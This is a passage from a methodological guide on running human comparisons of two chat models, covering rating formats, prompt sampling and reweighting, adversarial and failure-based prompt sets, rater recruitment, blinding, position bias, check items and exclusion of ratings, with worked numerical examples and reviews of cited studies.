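| Rating from 1 to 5 | 26 minutes | Llama, Luminous, Mistral | 32 | €169 |
| Yes, no or don't know | 33 minutes | Llama, Luminous, Mistral | 382 | €2,492 |
| Best-worst choice | 38 minutes | Mistral, Llama, Luminous | 285 | €2,179 |
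| Pairwise comparison | 61 minutes | Luminous, Llama, Mistral | 299 | €3,673 |

The researchers write that Mistral came last under every method, but their own scores put it second under best-worst choice, as in the table.

Popp and colleagues conclude that results depend on the method. That is plausible, but their study is too small to establish it. Each method had a different group of five people, and the average ratings of Llama, Luminous and Mistral were 2.89, 2.81 and 2.72 out of 5. Differences that small could come from who was in each group. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that five people per method are too few for meaningful comparisons between the models.

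The choice of texts affected the results more than the method did. On the 1-to-5 scale, Luminous's two texts averaged 4.22 and 1.40, while GPT-4's averaged 3.98 and 3.90. Luminous's worst text was a colon followed by the letters A to E, which no method would have ranked highly. GPT-4 won because its worst text was still good. If the researchers had used only each model's best text, GPT-4 would have come last under three of the four methods. The team should therefore use each model's responses without picking out good or bad ones, and look at the spread of scores as well as the average.

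The estimates of rater effort, which favor absolute rating, also call for caution. The number of raters needed is based on effects measured on five people. Pairwise comparison took more work partly because participants compared every text with every other, which meant 28 pairs and 280 judgments, against 80 for absolute rating. Each pairwise judgment took about 13 seconds on average, and each rating about 20. A team comparing two models has only one pair per prompt, so it avoids most of that extra work.

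The interviews are more useful than the rankings. Three of the five people who did pairwise comparisons found the work tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed as a result. Two of the five who answered yes or no wanted an option for partly true statements. All five who used the 1-to-5 scale disliked having to scroll back to the text. A team can fix this by keeping the text on screen.

The criteria caused more trouble than the formats. Nine of the 20 participants struggled to judge whether a text was honest, partly because that seemed to require knowing what the model intended. Others couldn't separate readability from fluency. The definitions probably made this worse, since several came from the documentation of an automatic evaluation tool. The definition of "answer relevancy" described how relevant the supplied passage was to the question, and every text had the same passage.

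Participants often needed to ask a supervisor what a criterion meant, and they rarely used the comment box without a reminder. So someone from the team should sit with the first few raters and listen to their questions, so that the team can clarify confusing criteria before collecting weeks of bad data.

### Comparisons and ratings from the same experts

Popp and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the raters. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) could in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, because the same experts judged the same items in both formats. However, the items were images of 150 Chinese paintings, divided into three categories with five experts each. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared 612 pairs of them on each quality, with ties allowed.

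The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured how similar the experts' rankings were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons produced more similar rankings in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the difference was largest for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings, so the comparisons may have done better only because there were more of them. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when they used equal numbers of each. They also cite a machine translation study by Song and colleagues, in which raters agreed with each other more when comparing two translations side by side than when marking errors in one.

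Comparisons alone can't show whether the top painting is a masterpiece or just the best of a poor group. The researchers therefore anchored the rankings to paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. The comparisons mostly determined the order of the paintings, and the ratings determined where they fell on the 1-to-5 scale.

It isn't clear how far the result applies to chat responses. Unlike paintings, they can get facts wrong, such as a tax deadline, and comparing two long answers takes more memory than comparing two pictures. But the combination makes sense for text too, because the team needs comparisons to detect small differences between A and B, and a judgment of each response on its own to see whether it is good enough to use.

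### Project Lily

OpenAI appears to use absolute ratings with written reasons to improve ChatGPT. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a September report for the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations and judge possible responses. He relies on leaked documents, including instruction guides and the rating system. Other outlets added some details, but they were summarizing his reporting and don't independently confirm it.

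The contractor first reads the prompt, which may be a whole conversation, then summarizes what the user wants. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reports that the summary is one sentence long and that the contractor then compares four responses. The contractor must note at least three ways they match or depart from the behavior OpenAI wants, score each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and justify the choice in writing. Medical, legal and financial responses without sources get extra scrutiny.

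Having raters write down the user's intent is worth copying, because it can expose the kind of misreading that worried the InstructGPT researchers. If one rater writes "wants the deposit back" and another writes "wants to know if the landlord is allowed to keep it", the team can see that they scored the responses against different readings of the request. But contractors see the four responses together, so a 6 may partly mean "better than the other three", and the scores are probably less absolute than they look.

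The guides are meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and stop it from presenting itself as human. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives examples: ChatGPT may say "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like" or anything that begins "as a chef, I like to". Raters can apply these examples more easily than an instruction to avoid sounding human. However, a reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and are often contradictory. If the meaning of a 5 changes between March and June, the team can't compare scores from the two months.

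Contractors also don't check facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware, so a high score in Project Lily doesn't mean the response is accurate. The project is meant to improve the model, and the reports don't describe it as a test for deciding whether to release a model.

Using real conversations also creates a privacy problem. Contractors don't see usernames, but some see a summary of the user's past conversations, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI filters out personal information but acknowledges that the filter can miss sensitive details. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. Users can opt out, but a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading them. Any team that shows real conversations to raters should tell its users plainly that it does so, remove personal details first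 and give raters a way to report any that were missed.

### Judging one criterion at a time

When raters judge several qualities at once, a pleasant tone can raise their opinion of everything else. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, dealt with this by assigning one criterion to each pair of conversations that raters compared. In these conversations, a language model acted as a customer-service agent for an airline, bank, shop or telecom company, and could look things up and take actions such as rebooking a ticket.

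The criteria were friendliness, task resolution and communication clarity, and each definition specified what raters should ignore. For friendliness, the instruction was "Judge the manner, not whether the request was resolved." For task resolution, raters judged the outcome and ignored the manner. The task resolution definition also covered requests that company policy forbids, which raters would otherwise have disagreed about. Plainly refusing such a request and explaining why counted as resolving it, while quietly granting it didn't.

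Six raters in two groups of three each judged 75 pairs of conversations. They had to choose one conversation from each pair and say whether they were guessing, leaning or certain. All three raters in a group made the same choice for 51% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was clearly higher on the 41 pairs where all three were certain, so asking about confidence helps show which forced choices deserve less weight.

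Raters still disagreed a lot despite the careful wording, and the researchers didn't test vaguer definitions for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the wording helped. The pairs may also have been an easy test of the wording. In the full set of 1,000 pairs, an automatic check found that both conversations had the same outcome 84% of the time, so raters probably seldom had to choose between a friendly agent that failed and a curt one that succeeded.

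The team can put the questions for all criteria on one page, in a fixed order, and include in each one what raters should ignore. This saves raters from rereading the same responses in a separate pass for each criterion.

### A sample guideline

The team might give its raters this guideline for comparing A and B:

1. Read the whole prompt and write one sentence about what the user wants. If you can't tell, skip the item. If you see a name, address or other personal detail, report it and skip the item.
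2. Read the fact note, if there is one. If you think it is wrong, tell us, but use it for this item.
3. For each response, answer yes or no: does it do everything the prompt asks? Ignore the tone. Ignore length limits too, because a program checks them.
4. For each response, answer yes or no: does it repeat or rely on a mistake in the prompt, or contradict the fact note? Highlight the words if so.
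5. In another color, highlight anything about the manner that would bother you as the user, such as praise for the question. There is no right answer here.
6. Choose the response that would leave the user with less to fix, look up or ask again. If there is no difference, choose "equal, both usable" or "equal, neither usable".
7. Give your reason in one line.

If the extra questions add a minute per pair, the 600 judgments will take ten more hours.

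The guideline should also include a worked example of a hard case, such as the tenant who wants an email reminding the landlord of the 14-day limit when the fact note lists it as 30 days. Response 1 is a polite email that requests the deposit "as soon as possible". It leaves out the 14 days but doesn't tell the tenant that the figure is wrong. Response 2 is the same email, followed by a line to the tenant explaining the real limit.

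Raters could reasonably disagree about Response 1, so the guideline includes the answers. In step 3, both responses get a yes, because a response can do what the user asked without including a false claim. In step 4, both get a no, because neither repeats or relies on the 14 days. In step 6, Response 2 wins, because a tenant who receives Response 1 still has to find out the real limit and may quote the wrong one in the next email.

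## Choosing the prompts

A win rate measured on one set of prompts applies to other prompts only if they are similar. Before collecting prompts, the team should write down its population, meaning all the requests it wants the result to cover. For the choice between models A and B, that could be "everything adult users will ask our assistant over the next six months". Users haven't written those requests yet, so the team needs 200 prompts that can represent them.

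### The mix of prompts

Suppose B wins 70% of comparisons on writing prompts and 40% on coding prompts. On a set with 80% writing and 20% coding, B wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. On a set with 30% writing and 70% coding, it wins 21% + 28% = 49%. The models, raters and guideline are the same, but the first result favors B and the second is close to a draw. At these rates, B comes out ahead whenever more than a third of the prompts are about writing.

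Stratified sampling lets the team control the mix of prompts. The team divides the population into groups, decides how many prompts it wants from each, and draws them at random within each group. If the assistant's traffic is 80% writing and 20% coding, a plain random sample of 200 prompts would contain about 40 coding prompts, though chance could easily make it 30 or 50. A team that cares about coding might take 100 prompts of each kind instead. If B then wins 70 of the writing prompts and 40 of the coding prompts, its overall win rate is 55%, but that figure doesn't reflect the assistant's traffic, where writing prompts are four times as common as coding prompts.

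To correct this, the team reweights the results by multiplying each group's win rate by the group's share of real traffic and adding the results, which brings the overall win rate back to 64%. Each writing prompt then counts 1.6 times and each coding prompt 0.4 times. If writing later drops to 60% of traffic, the team can recalculate the win rate as 58% without paying for new ratings, provided the prompts within each group haven't changed much. The separate rates also show that B would be worse for coding users, so the team might keep A for them.

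Reweighting corrects only the sizes of the groups. If all the coding prompts come from one colleague who writes Python, they won't represent users who write database queries, whatever their weight. A group with very few prompts also makes the result unstable. If five coding prompts account for 20% of the weight, each one can move the overall win rate by four percentage points.

### What people ask

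A team with an existing product can classify a random sample of its own logs to find the share of each type of prompt, but a team without one has to start from published data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one user message from each. A language model sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher read them.

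| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including coding | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

A prompt set that matched ChatGPT's traffic in July 2024 would have had far too much writing in it a year later. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarize text the user had supplied, so a tenant who asks for a new email about a deposit is less typical than one who pastes in an angry draft and wants it made polite. In 11% of all messages, the user expressed a view or a feeling without asking for anything, and people who invent test prompts seldom think to include such messages.

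Computer programming made up only 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with a study of Anthropic's Claude, in which about a third of work-related conversations were about coding. Part of the gap arises because the ChatGPT figure covers all messages, but even among work-related messages, all technical help together made up just over 10%. ChatGPT's mix of prompts would therefore be a poor choice for evaluating a coding assistant.

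The sample left out business and education accounts, logged-out users, users under 18, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of sharing data for training. OpenAI now publishes regular updates, and its *Signals individual data* covers messages up to September 2026. This data still excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the leading uses, while images and other media have reached 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

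These shares count messages, so people who write a lot count for more. If one user sends 300 prompts a month and 30 others send 10 each, about half of a random sample of prompts will come from one person. Such a sample suits a team that wants to know how the typical request will go, but not one that wants to know how the typical user will fare. For part of their study, Chatterji and colleagues drew one sample in proportion to messages and another with at most six messages per user. Prompts from a product's launch month will also miss some of the variety that develops as people keep using it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that within six months of signing up, people had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried.

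### Logs, written prompts and public benchmarks

Logged conversations are the best source for a decision about an existing product, once the team has dealt with privacy. They contain the typos, missing details and pasted spreadsheets that real users send. But the logs come from people using model A, and people stop asking for things that don't work. If A is very bad at planning train journeys, few users will still ask it for help with them, so a sample of the logs would contain few prompts that could show B is good at it.

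Prompts written for the purpose can fill such gaps. They also suit rare but serious cases, such as a question about an overdose, that might not turn up in 200 random prompts. Their weakness is that they reflect the writer's idea of a user. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), from the freelance marketplace Upwork, worked hard to avoid this in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. They hired professional writers to create conversations in which, for example, a chef guides a beginner through a recipe or an adviser helps a student choose a major. The writers received a scenario and some style guidance, and decided for themselves how the conversation went and when it ended. Proofreaders and other writers then reviewed each conversation.

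The conversations are natural, but they are between two people, because the writers also wrote the assistant's side. The dataset also excludes coding and complex mathematics by design. Results on it can show whether a model can carry on an everyday conversation, which is what the researchers wanted, but not how the model would do on the traffic in the table above.

Public benchmark prompts are free and allow comparison with published results. Their main problem is that a model may have seen them in training, sometimes with good answers attached. The newer model, B, has usually had more opportunity to see them, so the bias tends to favor it. A team can test for this by changing details of a prompt, such as names, amounts and dates, and checking whether the responses get worse. New prompts are safer. Malik and colleagues collected new prompts from people for RewardBench 2 instead of reusing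 those from existing tests.

A team's own logs can have the same problem, so the team should draw its training and test prompts from different users where it can, as InstructGPT's developers did. It should also use test prompts logged after B's training data ends.

### Deliberately difficult prompts

An adversarial prompt is one designed to make a model fail. Such prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but people often misread the resulting failure rates. In April 2026, for example, CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, published *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

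The figure comes from *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller, Marcon and colleagues, BMJ Open, 2026). In February 2025, the researchers asked five chatbots the same 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per topic judged the 250 responses. They counted a response as problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional advice could plausibly end up with ineffective treatment or be harmed. By that definition, 49.6% of the responses were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly).

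The researchers picked topics where misinformation is common and designed the questions to push the models toward it. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* mentions a question about how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes that there are some. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists others that look like things anyone might ask, such as "Are hepatitis B vaccines effective?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?"

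The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. Some were closed, often with one correct answer, while others were open-ended and asked for several items in a list. The open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic responses. With more closed questions, the same chatbots would probably have looked better, just as B looks better with more writing prompts. The mix of topics mattered too, because the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

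The study is good evidence that these chatbots often gave bad answers to adversarial prompts, and it shows developers where to look for problems. It doesn't estimate how often someone with an ordinary health question gets a bad answer, which would take a random sample of the questions people actually ask. The researchers warned that their adversarial approach may have overstated the problem, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The Nightly nevertheless described the study as a real-world test.

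The result also comes from old models, including Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.3 and, according to Hedrih, the November 2022 version of ChatGPT, which was more than two years old when the researchers tested it. Studies with other prompts have reported much lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used patients' questions about respiratory problems and much newer models. Its judges found 88% of ChatGPT-5.5's responses clinically acceptable, 81% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 74% of Grok 4.1's. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* took 20 prompts on hand, foot and mouth disease from public-health sources and Google search trends, and found 5% to 15% of each chatbot's responses unsafe.

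Chatbots have probably improved, but these numbers can't establish it, because the studies differ in their illnesses, judges and definitions of a bad answer as well as in their models. A fair test would ask current models the same 50 questions and judge the answers by the same criteria, but even then the models might have been trained on the published study.

The team can put adversarial prompts in a separate set. B accepted more mistaken assumptions than A in the sample the team read, so the team could measure that weakness more precisely with 50 prompts that each contain a mistake. If B goes along with 20 of the mistakes and A with 8, that is important evidence that B accepts mistakes more readily than A. It doesn't show that B misleads 40% of its users, because every prompt in the set was chosen to contain a mistake. For the same reason, the team should keep these prompts out of the 200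 that represent ordinary traffic.

### Prompts on which the old model failed

Many teams collect the prompts that the current model got wrong and test the new model on them. This can make the new model look much better even when it is no better.

Suppose A and B are equally good, and each fails at random half the time on any given prompt. The team runs A on 200 prompts, keeps the 100 on which it fails, and runs B on those. B succeeds on about 50, so it scores about 50% and A scores 0%, because the team threw out every prompt on which A succeeded. If the team had started with B and kept B's failures, A would have appeared to win by the same margin.

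The remedy is to generate new responses from both models to the 100 kept prompts. A then succeeds on about half of them, as B does.

A team using real logs can easily end up comparing model B's average responses with model A's worst. This happens when the team collects prompts from complaints or thumbs-down clicks about A, then compares B's new responses with the ones users complained about.

Fresh responses remove the part of the difference that comes from luck, but the choice of prompts can still be unfair. Suppose A always fails on tax questions and always succeeds on travel questions, while B does the reverse. A set made up of A's failures contains only tax questions, so B will win every comparison however often the team regenerates the responses. That result shows that B fixes A's problems with tax, but the set contains no travel questions, so it can't be used to find the problems B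 would introduce there. To build a hard set for comparing the two, the team can run both models once, keep the prompts on which at least one of them failed, and then generate fresh responses. It can also ask people who haven't seen either model's responses to pick difficult prompts.

### Easy prompts and hard sets

Many real prompts are too easy to show which of two good models is better. If a user asks for the capital of Portugal, both will give the correct answer, and having three raters compare the responses will only produce a tie.

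Suppose the models tie on 120 of 200 prompts, B wins 50 and A wins 30. B's win rate is 55% if ties count as half-wins and 62.5% if they are excluded. The team can use the 55% figure to judge how much users will notice if it switches models, though on most prompts they won't notice any difference. It can use the 62.5% figure to judge which model is better on the prompts where the difference is noticeable.

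To avoid paying raters for all those ties, a team can try to remove easy prompts beforehand. Two benchmarks made this popular. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) selected 1,024 tasks from more than a million logged conversations. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) built Arena-Hard from about 200,000 prompts sent to a public voting site, whose visitors may be testing models as much as using them. A language model scored the prompts on seven qualities, including complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, and the researchers kept 500.

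Such filters separate models with far fewer prompts, but they also change the mix of tasks. Suppose the team has 1,000 logged prompts, 800 for writing and 200 for coding, and its filter keeps 10% of the writing prompts and 60% of the coding prompts. That leaves 80 writing and 120 coding prompts. With the same win rates as before, 70% and 40%, B's overall result drops from 64% to 52% only because a larger share of the coding prompts passed the filter as hard. The team can reweight the two groups to their original shares, but the remaining writing prompts may still be unusual ones, such as a request for a legal summary instead of a birthday message.

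Arena-Hard's second version, from 2025, has a group of 250 creative writing prompts alongside 500 hard ones, which keeps the two kinds of result separate. HealthBench has a hard subset of 1,000 conversations, chosen because leading models did badly on them. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% on the full set and 32% on the hard subset. Someone who saw only the second score could easily underestimate how well the model did on the full set.

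The team should base its decision on a random or reweighted sample that includes the easy prompts. A hard set is more useful when engineers want to know what to fix next, or when two models are so close that an ordinary sample produces almost all ties.

### Near-duplicates and languages

Logs contain many prompts that are almost the same. If a class of 30 students pastes in the same homework question, the team learns little more from those 30 prompts than it would from one. Treating them as 30 separate results makes the team too confident, because a model that handles the question badly will lose all 30 comparisons.

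A program can find exact copies, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and flag prompts that share long runs of words for someone to check. But deleting all but one copy gives common requests too little weight. If 10% of users ask the assistant to make an email more polite, that request should carry 10% of the weight. The team can group near-duplicates, draw a few at random from each group, and weight them so that together they count in proportion to the group's size.

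Language needs the same attention as topic. According to OpenAI, by June 2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. An English-only test can't measure how well a model serves them. Translated English prompts are a poor substitute because they keep the subjects and style of English speakers' questions. A tenant in São Paulo, for example, asks about Brazilian rental law and may mix formal and casual Portuguese in ways a translator wouldn't. The team should draw prompts from its logs in each important language and report the results for each language separately, since a strong English result can hide a weak Arabic one.

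### Long conversations

A message may make no sense outside its conversation. In an invented example from Chatterji and colleagues, a user asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then writes "10 more". They therefore gave their classifier up to ten earlier messages along with each one it sorted. A test set of only opening messages avoids this problem but leaves out corrections, follow-up questions and changes of mind, where models often go wrong.

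The usual method is to cut a conversation at some point and have each model write the next reply. Subasic and colleagues did this at every turn of their written conversations, always giving the model the writers' version of the earlier turns. Both models in a comparison then respond to the same history, but neither has to continue from its own earlier replies. If a model tends to stop taking the user's budget into account by the fifth message, or gets more flattering as a conversation goes on, a history written by someone else will partly hide the problem.

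With logged conversations, the earlier replies come from model A. If A misunderstood the tenant in its first reply and the tenant spent the next two messages correcting it, B has to continue from a misunderstanding it might not have caused. To cover what fixed histories miss, the team can have some people hold whole conversations with each model. These are slower to judge, and the two conversations soon diverge, so a few dozen alongside the main comparison is a sensible compromise.

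The length of the prompts matters as well as the number of turns. In the Upwork conversations, the history that raters read averaged 560 characters, or roughly 100 words. Good results on those conversations don't show that a model can find one clause in a 40-page lease. If users paste in long documents, the test set needs long documents too. The team should also check whether raters skip these prompts more often than others, because the remaining prompts would then no longer match what users send.

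### Which response to show

A chat model usually gives a different response each time it receives the same prompt. The team should decide in advance which response raters will see, and the simplest fair rule is to take the first one from each model. If someone regenerates a model's response because the first one was bad, the evaluation no longer measures what users will get.

Suppose models A and B each write a good response half the time. If an engineer generates four responses from B for each prompt and keeps the best, B will have a good response for 1 - 0.5⁴, or 94%, of prompts. If A is judged on its first response, it will have a good one for only 50%, so B will look far better even though the models are equal. If the finished product will generate four responses and select one automatically, the team should test B that way, with the same selection program and no help from the engineer.

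Both models should also run with the settings users will have, including the standing instructions, web search and any length limit. If B can search the web in the test but not in the product, its answer to the question about tax deadlines will be better in the test than the one users get.

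## Choosing raters and running the pass

The best rater for a response depends on what the rater has to judge. Someone who might have sent the prompt, such as a tenant with a withheld deposit, is the best judge of which response leaves the user with less to do. Checking whether a response did everything the prompt asked takes someone who knows the guideline well and applies it as carefully to the fiftieth item as to the first. Judging whether a dose of medicine is safe takes a pharmacist.

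People who are good at one of these jobs can be bad at another. A tax adviser will notice a wrong deadline but may find a patient explanation tedious, while a first-time filer may like the explanation and miss the error. The team choosing between models A and B can therefore have specialists write the fact notes, trained raters answer the yes/no questions, and ordinary users of the assistant choose the response that leaves less to do. If the team can't afford both trained raters and ordinary users, it can train some users to answer all the questions, since the fact notes cover correctness.

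Crowd workers, hired for short tasks through an online platform, are usually the cheapest raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers classified texts from published studies, and they agreed with other human coders less often than language models did. Each worker classified only 20 texts, to limit fatigue, so more practice might have narrowed the gap. Still, a team shouldn't assume that anyone who can read the guideline can apply it.

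### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work, used specialists throughout. People from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. They averaged 14 years of experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

OpenAI then recruited more experts from the same occupations to serve as raters. Each expert read the request and any reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and justified the ranking in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average. For each of 220 tasks, OpenAI generated three responses per model and had three experts compare each response with a human professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, per model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1,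 matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Much stronger models have since come out, so that figure is mainly of historical interest.

Even experienced professionals with an hour to spend often disagreed about whether the model's work or the human's was better. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting matching verdicts as 1, a tie against a clear choice as 0.5 and opposite choices as 0. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Someone who called everything a tie would also score 50%, or slightly more if the other person sometimes called ties too.

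OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for an expert. The 66% excludes 12 tasks that the grader couldn't handle reliably, such as those that required internet access. The grader also agreed less with the experts on the work of strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that language models favor their own output. The five-point gap matters more if the disagreements all favor OpenAI's models.

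### Recruitment, testing and the pilot

Suppose the team hires 12 raters to make its 600 judgments, 50 each. With the extra questions in the guideline, a judgment takes three to six minutes, so each rater has two and a half to five hours of work.

Recruitment filters screen out people who lack the language or background for the task. For example, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had raters label quotes from interviews about vaccination. It recruited people on Prolific who lived in the US or UK, spoke English as their first language, had attended college and had approval ratings of at least 95%. An approval rating only shows that earlier clients accepted someone's work, and those clients may not have checked it. The college requirement also makes raters less like the general public, which matters if they are meant to represent ordinary users.

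A qualification test identifies people who haven't understood the guideline. The vaccination researchers took four test questions from an earlier round, choosing quotes on which raters had agreed strongly. In one, a person says the $100 offered for getting vaccinated came at a good time, which matches the label "Support Incentives". Questions this easy identify people who aren't reading, but they don't show who can handle the hard cases. The team should add some hard questions that the guideline settles, such as a variation on its worked example. It shouldn't test matters of taste. If only people who share the engineers' dislike of "Great question!" pass, the raters will find B as annoying as the engineers do, whether or not users do.

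The team should pilot the guideline on the real rating page and watch the first few raters, so that it can catch problems with the page as well as the guideline. It can also use the pilot to get a realistic time per item, which it needs to set pay.

Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, show that watching raters work can reveal problems with the interface. They studied the 20 people in Popp and colleagues' comparison of rating methods. The definition of each criterion appeared only after a participant had held the pointer over a small "i" icon for a moment. Many participants moved on before it appeared, or clicked on the icon, which sent them to the top of the page. Most had trouble finding the instructions and definitions, so some of the confusion about honesty in that study may have arisen because some participants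 had never seen the definition.

The researchers redesigned the page for the 1-to-5 scale and tested it with five new participants. They added an introductory page and definitions that unfold with a click, kept the texts on screen side by side, and put all the criteria in one table. Participants chose the middle rating 33 times, compared with 59 on the old page, and wrote an average of 177 words of comments, compared with 52. They also took 16 minutes longer, mostly because they wrote more. Two of the five still struggled to find the definitions.

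The redesign was clearly easier to use, but it is less certain that it led to better ratings. The researchers also changed the labels on the scale, which could explain the drop in middle ratings, and each group had only five people. Their measure of consistency between raters rose from 0.965 to 0.975, but the confidence interval printed for both figures is -0.18 to 0.26, which contains neither, so at least some of these numbers must be wrong. The team can avoid the original problem without a redesign study by printing each definition directly under its question.

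### Calibration and the final guideline

After the pilot, all 12 raters judge the same 20 pairs alone, then meet to compare answers. This calibration catches differences in how people read the guideline, which don't show up while each rater works on different items. Raters should submit their answers before the discussion, and everyone should explain their reasons before the team gives its own view. Otherwise the newest rater will probably go along with the most confident one.

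Suppose four of the 12 raters say that a response with a bracketed placeholder for the landlord's name is incomplete. If the guideline doesn't mention placeholders, the team adds a rule, as it would after the pilot. If it already has such a rule, those four raters need more training instead.

The team then tests the revised guideline on new pairs, because raters who remember the discussion will agree on the old ones even if the new wording is no clearer. Once the guideline works, the team gives it a version number and stops changing it. The calibration pairs shouldn't count toward the win rate, since the raters have discussed them. If a serious gap turns up halfway through the main pass, the team must have the affected items rated again. If it only corrects the wording, ratings made before and after the change will follow different rules, which is the problem one reviewer complained about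 in Project Lily.

### Blinding and order

During the main pass, raters shouldn't know which model wrote which response. A rater who knows that B is the new model may expect it to be better, or may resent the company for replacing A. Even without names, a model's style can identify it. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but left the work unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

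It is usually right to leave the responses unedited, because raters would otherwise judge text that users never see. To check how well the blinding worked, the team can ask raters at the end to guess which model wrote several of the responses. If they are right far more than half the time, the win rate may partly reflect their opinions of the models. Engineers who built model B shouldn't rate, because they would recognize it from patterns in its responses.

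The position of the responses also affects the results. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but raters choose the left response 55% of the time. If B is always on the left, it wins 55% of the comparisons. If B is on the left half the time, it wins 55% of those comparisons and 45% of the rest, which averages to 50%. The individual judgments are still biased, but the biases cancel out in the total.

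Tossing a coin for each judgment is good enough with 600 judgments. If chance puts B on the left 320 times, position bias would raise B's win rate in an even contest only to 50.3%. Alternatively, a program can assign exactly 300 judgments to each order and vary the order between raters who see the same pair. The team should then compare B's win rate on the left with its win rate on the right. A large difference suggests that many raters are choosing by position, perhaps because they aren't reading both responses.

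Every rater should also get their items in a different random order. If everyone did the coding prompts last, they would be tired when they judged the coding responses, and a difference between coding and writing could come from fatigue. A very bad pair can make the next one look better than it is. Shuffling spreads these effects across both models and all types of prompt. Only the questions about a single pair keep their fixed order.

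### Check items and audits

Some raters pass the qualification test and then stop reading carefully. Hidden check items catch them. These look like ordinary items but contain a question with a settled answer, such as whether a response repeats the 14-day limit when the fact note gives 30 days.

A few check questions can't separate careful raters from guessers very well. Suppose a careful rater answers 95% of yes/no check questions correctly and a guesser 50%. With five questions and no mistakes allowed, 77% of careful raters pass and 3% of guessers do. Allowing one mistake raises those rates to 98% and 19%. With ten questions and two mistakes allowed, 99% of careful raters pass and only 5% of guessers do. The extra questions are worth paying for if the team plans to discard raters' work based on the results.

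Even a careful rater can apply the wrong rule to every item. In an audit, an experienced rater judges a random sample of items again, without seeing the first rater's answers or the models' names, and then reads the reasons the first rater gave. If those reasons keep mentioning length when the question was about false claims, the auditor will notice. The team should audit after the first day, while it can still retrain someone, and again at the end.

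The auditor isn't always right either. In GDPval, other experts reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to a human's, and in about 23% of their ratings they preferred GPT-5's work. If OpenAI had counted each of those as a mistake by the first expert, it would have blamed people for ordinary professional disagreement.

### Which judgments to throw out

The team should decide the grounds for excluding ratings before it sees which model is winning. Reasonable grounds include failing the check items or finishing a long comparison in ten seconds. The team should keep the excluded ratings so that it can calculate the win rate with and without them.

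Disagreeing with the majority isn't a good reason to exclude a rater. Suppose ten raters compare two emails, and seven choose B while three choose A because they find B groveling. Of the 45 possible pairs of raters, 24 agree (21 among the seven and 3 among the three), so agreement is 53%. If the team removes the three as unreliable, agreement rises to 100% and B's share of the votes rises from 70% to 100%. The remaining raters are no more consistent than before, and the team no longer knows that some users may hate B's tone.

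The same thing can happen less obviously when software scores raters by how often they match the majority and drops the lowest scorers. Those raters may be careless, but they may also belong to a group of users with different expectations. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that people disagree about responses for systematic reasons, and proposes a way of choosing responses that gives less weight to the ones likely to divide people. The method needs a measure of how much people disagree, which a dataset can't provide if the dissenting raters have been removed.

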